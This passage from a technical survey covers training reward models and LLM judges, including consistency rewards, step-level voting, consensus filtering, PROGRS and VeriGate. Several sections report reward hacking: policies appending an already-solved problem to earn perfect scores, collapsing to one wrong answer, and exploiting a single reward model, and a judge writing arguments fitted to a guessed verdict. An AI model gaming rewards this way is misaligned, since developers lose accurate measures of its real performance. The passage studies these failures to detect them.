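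On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, the added loss raised the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter reward model from 73.0% to 75.8%. Removing the token probabilities lowered accuracy only to 75.2%, while removing the neighbouring scores lowered it to 73.5%. The token probabilities, the focus of the derivation, therefore contributed little of the gain.

The reward model also improved selection among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solutions to MATH-500 problems, raising average accuracy over four sample sizes from 46.7% to 48.6%. A policy trained with its scores won 50.6% of comparisons against one trained with the baseline's scores and lost 47.3%. That gap is about 16 prompts out of 500 and could be chance.

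None of these results measures step accuracy, but one experiment gives indirect evidence. Zhou and colleagues judged each response by an average of its scores at successive tokens, weighted toward the end. When about 90% of the weight fell on the last 22 tokens, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter baseline dropped from 86.3% to 76.0%, while their model stayed at about 87%. Their model's scores just before the end were evidently more useful than the baseline's, but the experiment does not show whether the same is true near the start of a long response.

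### A judge's reasoning and its verdict

A generative judge's verdict can also contradict its own reasoning. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, trained a model to compare two answers to a question about an image, rewarding it for choosing the one people preferred. During training, the model sometimes reasoned that answer 2 was better but then printed "1". If people had preferred answer 1, the reward reinforced the contradiction.

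The researchers therefore had another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, check whether the reasoning supports the verdict. The reward is

result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format,

where each term is 1 or 0. The table compares this with simply adding the consistency bonus, assuming a correct format:

| Verdict | Reasoning supports it | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 2.0 | 2.0 |
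| Right | No | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | Yes | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose answer 2 is better, but the judge chooses answer 1 in all four attempts, twice with reasoning that supports the choice and twice without. Adding the bonus would favour the two attempts whose reasoning supports the wrong answer. With the multiplier, all four attempts earn 0.5, so coherence gives a wrong verdict no advantage.

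The multiplier does more to keep the verdict accurate than to keep the reasoning sound. If the reasoning wrongly settles on answer 1, the judge earns 0.5 for printing "1" and 1.5 for contradicting its reasoning and printing "2". A judge that can guess the preferred answer from its length earns the full 2.0 by writing an argument to fit the guess. The argument can be false, because the checking model checks only whether it leads to the verdict.

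R1-Reward chose the preferred answer 71.9% of the time on VL-RewardBench, compared with 64.8% before reinforcement learning. It is unclear how much the consistency term contributed, because Zhang, Lu and colleagues give no accuracy for a version without it. They report that removing it caused severe hallucinations and made stable evaluation difficult.

### Supervising each criterion

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses arguments written to fit a choice. Its judge compares two responses by listing criteria, deciding which response is better on each (or calling a tie), and then stating an overall preference. A second model, called a probe, is given the two responses and one criterion at a time, but not the judge's overall preference, so it cannot copy that preference. The judge's reward is 1 for the right overall preference, plus the share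 of its criterion verdicts that match the probe's, plus up to 0.2 for format.

Suppose the judge correctly prefers response A and credits A on all four of its criteria, but the probe's verdicts are A, A, tie and B. The judge earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. It would have earned 2.2 by matching the probe on all four. The same judgment would be perfectly consistent by R1-Reward's standard.

Chen and colleagues froze the probe before training the judge, so that the two could not drift towards the same mistakes. They also used reference criteria to teach the judge what to look for. During training, the judge's own model reread each evaluation with these criteria in its prompt, and the tokens that the criteria made more likely received the most weight.

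They tested the judge on HelpSteer3, where people had explained their preferences. Another language model turned those explanations into reference criteria and verdicts, then measured how well the judge's criteria matched them and how often its verdicts on matching criteria were right:

| Training | Overall preference | Match of criteria | Criterion verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.8 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
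| Overall preference only | 74.9 | 27.4 | 54.3 |
| Without reference criteria | 76.2 | 28.8 | 63.4 |
| Without the probe | 75.6 | 32.5 | 56.5 |
| Full method | 76.7 | 35.3 | 65.8 |

Rewarding only the overall preference made the judge better at choosing but worse at explaining its choices. During this training, its agreement with the probe fell sharply while its reward kept rising. The probe improved the criterion verdicts by about nine points but the criteria match by only one to three. Without reference criteria, that match stayed below its level before reinforcement learning. Without them, a judge might earn more reward by choosing criteria that are easy to assess but unimportant.

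The probe's errors remain a risk. It was trained on evaluations by a large Qwen model, and the judge, the probe and the model that computed the process measures all belong to the Qwen family. The measures are based on human explanations, so they are more independent than agreement with the probe, but a mistake common to the family could still go unnoticed. Training the probe for its task mattered more than its size. A 32-billion-parameter probe without that training produced a judge that averaged 78.9% accuracy on two preference benchmarks, while a trained 4-billion-parameter probe produced one that averaged 79.7%.

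### More verification instead of a reference answer

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used no outside labels. The researchers worked on mathematics, where reference answers exist, so they could measure how much performance they lost by not using them. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and Qwen3-32B checked every solution 16 times, about a million checks in all. A majority vote decided whether each step was correct. For each solution, the researchers picked one check that agreed with the majority on every step. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model to imitate the chosen checks.

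They trained one version to give verdicts alone and another to explain them. The F1 scores on ProcessBench were:

| Source of labels | Verdicts only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Checking with the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 16 checks, vote on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| 16 checks, vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Voting on each step gave slightly better results than showing the checking model the right answer. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the answer interferes with checking the steps, so the model accepts flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and rejects sound steps in solutions that do not. Copied outcomes produce the same error. However, the comparison appears to be between 16 checks without the answer and one check with it, so it does not show that the answer is useless. Voting among checks that used the answer might do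 better than either.

The researchers also labelled 788 steps without seeing the model's labels. Single checks matched the researchers' labels on 76% of steps, and the majority vote matched on 89%. If each check had an independent 76% chance of being right on every step, a majority vote of 16 checks would be right about 98% of the time. The gap between 89% and 98% suggests that the checks often made the same mistake on the same step, although errors in the researchers' labels may account for part of it. More votes would do little to remove shared mistakes.

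Part of the improvement could come from the checking model being larger than the reward model. With a 14-billion-parameter checking model, step-level voting still raised F1 from 61.8 to 65.1, so voting helps even when the checking model is no larger than the reward model.

The main safeguard is that the voting ends before the reward model starts to influence a policy. Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding a policy directly when its answer matched the most common answer among its 16 attempts. At first this policy did about as well as one rewarded for correct answers, but after 150 training steps it collapsed, having learned to give the same wrong answer every time. A policy rewarded by the finished reward model instead reached 47.4% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one rewarded by an answer checker.

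A fixed reward model can still be exploited. Some policies learned to append an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The reward model judged the appended problem and gave a perfect score, while accuracy on the real task fell almost to zero. Requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it blocked this exploit.

### Training a judge on its own votes

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, keep voting while the judge trains. The judge compares two responses eight times, with each vote recorded as +1 or −1, and the training label is

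label = sign of (average of current votes + average of past labels for this pair).

The first past label comes from the untrained judge. A vote earns 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it does not, and a label of zero gives no reward. Suppose the past labels average 0.5 and five of the eight current votes are −1, so the current votes average −0.25. The two averages sum to 0.25, which makes the label +1, so training treats the current majority as wrong.

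This rule makes the untrained judge's labels very hard to change. If a label is +1, the average of past labels starts at 1, and it takes eight opposing votes to cancel it. The label then becomes zero for that pass through the data, and reversing it takes seven or eight opposing votes in a later pass. There are only four passes, so most labels stay as the untrained judge set them. The past labels therefore stop the judge from changing its own targets during training but also preserve its original mistakes.

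That stability seems to be what makes the method work. Average accuracy on five preference benchmarks, for judges built on Qwen3-8B, was:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9 |
| Human labels | 72.5 |
| Current majority vote | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM | 73.5 |
| ConsistRM without past labels | 70.4 |

Training without past labels left the judge slightly worse than before. The full method also made a smaller judge, built on Qwen3-4B, less sensitive to the order of the responses. Its average accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 59.9% to 65.2% when a judgment counted as correct only if it was right with the two responses in both orders.

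Liang and colleagues add a bonus of 0.1 for written critiques that closely resemble the others, provided that the verdict matches the label. GRPO can magnify this small bonus. If all eight verdicts match the label and half the critiques earn the bonus, the rewards are 1.1 and 1.0. Dividing their differences from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. On pairs where the judge is unanimous, training therefore only makes its critiques more alike, even if the verdict is wrong. The method most needs to avoid these confident, shared errors, but neither the past labels nor the bonus guards against them.

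The method also used some human labels, although Liang and colleagues describe it as free of human annotation. Before training, they removed every pair on which the judge matched the human label in all eight attempts. A developer without human labels could remove pairs on which all eight attempts agreed, but could not tell which of those the judge got wrong.

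## Testing whether the step verdicts improved, and correcting them

Training on outcomes, preferences or votes does not show whether step verdicts are right. A reward model trained on outcomes will usually get better at predicting them, but its step verdicts may stay the same or get worse, as they did for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under TIPS.

Fan, Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.81) between step accuracy and outcome accuracy across the 20 models they tested on AgentProcessBench. More capable models tend to do better at both tasks, so a correlation across models does not show that raising one model's outcome accuracy will improve its step verdicts.

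Pairwise judges can choose well but give poor reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the response people preferred about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons matched the human ones almost 50% less. For one prompt that limited some advertisements to 100 characters, o3-mini credited a response for labelling its advertisements "Under 100 Characters", while o3 checked their length. *RightDiff* (2026) reports a similar result during training. Over 200 steps, a judge rewarded only for its choices earned about as much reward for them as a judge also rewarded for its reasons, but the first judge's reasons steadily worsened.

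### Step labels that do not come from outcomes

The test needs step labels from people who have not seen the outcome. Monte Carlo labels are unsuitable because they measure how likely an episode is to succeed from a given step, which outcome training also teaches. The developer can reuse the episodes from the four-cell check, except any used to choose a setting such as λ or α. No test task should appear in the training data, even in a different attempt, because the reward model may have learned its answer.

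It is also safer not to show annotators a language model's labels. Fan, Chen and colleagues gave their annotators labels from three models as guidance, then had a separate group relabel 100 episodes without that guidance. The new labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps, compared with 89.1% agreement between the original annotators. The researchers conclude that the guidance mostly made the work easier. But the gap could reflect some influence from the models' labels, which matters if the test is meant to catch errors that models share.

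### Scoring the four kinds of step

The sample in the four-cell check had 320 labelled steps from 30 successful and 20 failed episodes. Suppose a developer runs the reward model on these steps before and after outcome training and counts the correct verdicts:

| Steps | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, in successful episodes | 162 | 146 | 156 |
| Bad, in successful episodes | 18 | 12 | 4 |
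| Good, in failed episodes | 63 | 50 | 20 |
| Bad, in failed episodes | 77 | 52 | 68 |
| Process accuracy | 320 | 260 (81%) | 248 (78%) |
| Outcome accuracy | 320 | 217 (68%) | 281 (88%) |

Outcome accuracy here is the share of verdicts that match the episode's outcome. Before training, 217 verdicts matched. Of these, 152 were "good" verdicts in successful episodes (146 correct and 6 mistaken) and 65 were "bad" verdicts in failed episodes (52 correct and 13 mistaken).

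Outcome accuracy rose by 20 points while process accuracy fell by almost four. The model became much worse at judging steps whose quality doesn't match the episode's outcome. It now catches 22% of the mistakes in successful episodes, down from 67%, and recognises 32% of the good steps in failed episodes, down from 79%. Gains on steps where copying the outcome gives the right answer offset most of these losses, but those gains are not evidence of better judgment.

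Separate totals for successful and failed episodes would not fully reveal the problem. In successful episodes, the number of correct verdicts rose from 158 to 160 out of 180, even though the model now misses 14 of the 18 bad steps. A developer should therefore report all four rates and read the bad steps in successful episodes and the good steps in failed ones. If training has taught the model to judge steps, its verdicts on these two groups should improve too.

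Eighteen bad steps are too few to estimate a rate precisely, so labelling more successful episodes would help. The developer also needs to decide in advance how to count neutral steps, because a reward model could appear to have improved just by labelling more or fewer of them +1. Fan, Chen and colleagues found that even the strongest models labelled too many steps +1, often including neutral ones.

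### Judges for comparison

The untrained judge should receive the same prompt as the trained judge and produce the same number of verdicts per step, because changing the prompt alone can alter a judge's score considerably. Ideally, the comparison should also include a judge trained on randomly assigned outcomes, with the same prompt and number of verdicts.

It is also useful to compare the verdicts with a rule that calls every step good. On AgentProcessBench, this rule would match roughly 63% of the human labels, estimated from the published shares of good steps. Qwen3-8B matched 57.1% without reasoning and 63.2% with it. An untrained judge could therefore gain several points just by labeling more steps good.

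To test whether the trained model's step verdicts have become predictions of the episode's outcome, the developer can show a judge only the task and the final step, ask whether the episode succeeded, and use its answer as the verdict on every step. If this judge predicted all 50 outcomes in the sample correctly, its verdicts would be right for 239 of the 320 steps, or 75%. The trained model was right for 78% of steps, only slightly more, while the untrained model was right for 81%.

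If a judge reads the whole episode before labelling any step, as in TIPS, the developer can also test it by swapping the ending. The fridge episode and a successful cup episode can share their first four steps, so the verdict on "clean the cup" should be the same in both. If the verdict often changes with the ending, the judge is using the outcome to label earlier steps. This test is not useful for the reward model in *RLAnything*, which is never given the later steps.

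### Signs of collapse

A collapsed judge that scores steps one at a time may approve all the early steps and react only at the end, as Jia, Fang and colleagues saw with maximum pooling. A judge that reads the whole episode may give every step the same verdict. Both patterns are visible without step labels.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues recorded which step several published process reward models scored lowest in solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. For four of the models, it was the final step in more than 40% of solutions. If every step of an eight-step solution were equally likely to score lowest, the share would be 12.5%. Two of the four models had been trained with the log-ratio method of Yuan and colleagues, which learns from outcomes.

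A high share is a warning, but some solutions do go wrong only at the end. The developer should compare the position of the lowest score with the position of the first error that people marked.

Best-of-N selection hides this kind of collapse. Whether a developer multiplies the step scores or takes the minimum, the lowest score has the most influence on a solution's rank. If the lowest score is usually on the final step, selection depends mainly on the final answer, which is also the only thing best-of-N evaluation checks.

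A stricter judge can do worse on this test. Suppose one solution reaches the right answer through a false step, and another reaches a wrong answer through an error that the stricter judge misses. If that judge catches the false step, it will choose the wrong answer, while a less careful judge may miss the false step and choose the right one.

ProcessBench has 521 solutions that reach the right answer but contain a wrong step. A model that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels located the error in about 33% of them, while a version trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels did so in about 4%. The two models' scores differed by only 0.6 points in best-of-eight selection.

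The best way to combine a model's step scores also helps show what those scores measure. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that models trained on Monte Carlo labels selected answers best when only the last score counted, while models trained on human labels or a judge's labels did better with the product or minimum of the scores. If ignoring the earlier scores improves selection, they are probably forecasts of success that the last score supersedes.

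### Coherence without the question

A reward model can assess every step and still overlook whether the steps answer the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this by altering the input to four published reward models for mathematics. They then used the resulting scores to choose among 16 solutions (for two Skywork models) or eight (for two Llama models). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four benchmarks:

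| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama outcome model | Llama process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of solution removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last half of solution removed | 64.6 | 64.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Question from another problem | 65.4 | 64.7 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
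| No selection, one attempt | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

Removing the question lowered the Skywork models' performance by only 0.4 and 0.2 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores depend mainly on whether a solution is coherent and little on the problem it is meant to solve.

The Llama results are less clear. Without the question, the outcome model lost 3.0 of the 10.4 points that selection had added. With a question from another problem, both Llama models did worse than a single attempt, so they evidently respond to a mismatch between question and solution. The question may also be partly redundant in this test, because all the candidates attempt the same problem and a solution usually repeats the problem's numbers.

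The finding suggests that a coherent solution to a misread problem could score well. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, policies earned perfect scores by appending an unrelated problem they had already solved. A developer can check for this weakness by changing the goal. If the cup task becomes "clean a bowl and put it in the microwave", the verdict on "take the bowl" should change from bad to good. If verdicts rarely change when the goal does, the model is scoring how plausible the steps look.

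### Keeping only the labels that two methods agree on

If the step verdicts have not improved, a developer can train the reward model on better labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues labelled each solution with both Monte Carlo estimation and a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They kept a solution only if the two methods agreed on where the error was, which they call consensus filtering.

Agreement is informative when the two methods make different mistakes. Suppose Monte Carlo estimation labels 70% of solutions correctly, the judge labels 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 56% of solutions and both are wrong on 6%. Even if they gave the same wrong label whenever both were wrong, about 90% of the labels the filter kept would be right.

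The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these scored much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. At this scale, the reward model needed less training data with the filter than with the judge alone, but the developer still had to label every solution twice.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues then applied the method to a larger collection, cutting it from three million solutions to 1.5 million. Their final 7-billion-parameter model reached an average F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. It located the error in about 56% of the 521 solutions that reached the right answer despite containing an error. When choosing among eight solutions, it picked a correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 66.2% for a majority vote.

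However, the filter discards many recovered mistakes, such as taking the bowl, because the Monte Carlo label is "correct" but a good judge calls the step wrong.

Consensus filtering is better than a consistency objective when a developer can restart the policy from any step and has a judge that is already fairly accurate. Both conditions usually hold in mathematics. Restarting an agent is harder because some tool calls, such as sending an email, are difficult to reverse.

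### Relabelling steps that later needed repair

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* keeps recovered mistakes in the data and corrects their labels. A continuation counts as a failure for the step being labelled if a language model finds that a later step repaired it. The bowl step's hard label changes from "correct" to "wrong" when all seven of its successful continuations put the bowl back.

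This correction cannot help a sound step whose continuations all fail, because those failures give no evidence that the step was right. For these cases, the noise-aware paper trains a reward model on the corrected labels, then compares the model's score for each step with the step's label. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label. The process runs three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A label of 0 on a step that the model scores at 0.9 therefore becomes 0.9, while a label of 1 on a step scored at 0.8 stays unchanged until the last round.

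With 128,000 solutions, the average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 for ordinary Monte Carlo labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after retraining. The 44.3 may be slightly too low, since the accuracies reported beside it imply 47.0. Best-of-eight accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.9%, about the same as the 75.8% from a majority vote.

The retraining stage relies on few labels still being wrong after the first correction. But on PRM800K, using the same models that produced the training labels, the first correction raised agreement with human labels only from 66.5% to 69.3%. With that much noise, a strong disagreement between model and label could easily be the model's mistake, which relabelling would make permanent. Relabelling helped on average in the paper's tests, but these covered only models of up to 7 billion parameters and did not include using them to train a policy.

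This method suits a developer who already has Monte Carlo labels and a policy that often repairs its own errors. The first correction here pushes the verdicts on such errors towards "bad", which counters the push towards "good" from consistency feedback. The language model that finds the repairs can be small, since one with 7 billion parameters did about as well as one twice its size.

### Comparing failed attempts with each other

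A developer whose real aim is a better policy can leave the reward model unchanged and use the outcome to limit the influence of its scores. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call their version PROGRS. The advantage of each attempt is

advantage = outcome advantage + w × process score,

where w sets the weight of the process score. In a successful attempt, the process score keeps its full value. In a failed one, PROGRS first subtracts the average score of all the failed attempts at the same problem.

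In one example, a policy had to find the maximum of a fraction with four variables. It assumed that all four were equal and answered 3/4, although the right answer is about 0.81. The argument was orderly and received a process score of 0.736. Subtracting 0.643, the average for failed attempts at that problem, left an adjusted score of only 0.093. This subtraction makes the bonuses for the failed attempts add up to zero, while still letting the policy learn which failures contained better steps. Otherwise, every failed attempt with a positive score would get a bonus, and the policy could learn to write convincing wrong solutions.

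PROGRS also lowers the process score when step scores fluctuate. It divides the solution into groups of three steps and reduces each group's average according to how much its scores vary. For example, a group with scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 averages 0.70 but receives 0.47.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with eight attempts per problem. It solved 74.9% of MATH-500, compared with 68.4% when trained on outcomes alone and 69.7% when trained on outcomes with 16 attempts. Without centring, accuracy fell to 67.8%, so adding the raw process scores was slightly worse than using outcomes alone. Removing the penalty for fluctuating scores lowered accuracy to 71.8%.

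With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS did better than the stronger outcome-only run on three benchmarks, including MATH-500 (81.5% against 77.3%), but worse on the other three, including AMC 2023 (57.0% against 66.0%). Counting attempts also understates the compute PROGRS uses, because the reward model has to score every step.

PROGRS is preferable to a consistency objective when a good step judge already exists. Its scores came from a version of Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' consensus-filtered 7-billion-parameter model. PROGRS does not improve that model, so it does not help a developer whose goal is better step verdicts.

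### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) restricts the step scores further. If some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, the policy learns from the outcomes alone. The reward model's step scores are used only when every attempt fails and the outcomes give GRPO nothing to learn from. Before training, the paper's 1.5-billion-parameter policy failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in the MATH dataset, and after one pass through the data it still did on 39.9%.

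When the reward model takes over, VeriGate credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. It then standardises these sums across all the steps of all the attempts. Average accuracy over six benchmarks shows the effect of restricting the scores to these problems:

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 24.8 |
| Product of step scores on every problem | 10.0 |
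| Product of step scores only when every attempt fails | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step credits on every problem | 21.7 |
| Full VeriGate | 27.8 |

Most of the benefit comes from using step scores only on problems where every attempt had failed. With that restriction, even the crude product of step scores beat outcome-only training.

Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains of about 20% for this policy and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The average absolute gains were 3.0 and 1.6 points. Most of the smaller policy's gain came from one benchmark, AMC. The larger policy's improvement on AIME, from 6.67% to 10.00%, comes from solving one more problem.

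The step credits are also flawed because they favor earlier steps. If three steps each score 0.9, summing the scores from each step to the end gives credits of 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9, although the steps are equally good. Longer solutions also produce larger sums. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum leaves the advantages unchanged, which rules out one way of exploiting the reward model. But if a policy learns a style that raises every step's score by 0.1, the sums rise by different amounts and the advantages can change.

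A second model, not used in training, scored each policy's solutions to hard problems to check whether the policy had exploited the original reward model. The policy trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 with the original reward model but only 0.03 with the second. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 with the original and 0.14 with the second. The two policies solved almost the same small share of these problems, so the first policy had mostly learned to score well with one particular reward model. A developer can run the same check after training a policy with any step judge.

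VeriGate is a better choice than a consistency objective when the checker is reliable, the policy fails every attempt at many problems, and the step judge is useful but easy to exploit. PROGRS uses step scores on every problem, so it depends more on the quality of the judge. A new agent task may have no usable step judge, in which case neither method has reliable scores. A consistency objective can then help train a judge, if the outcomes are informative about the steps.
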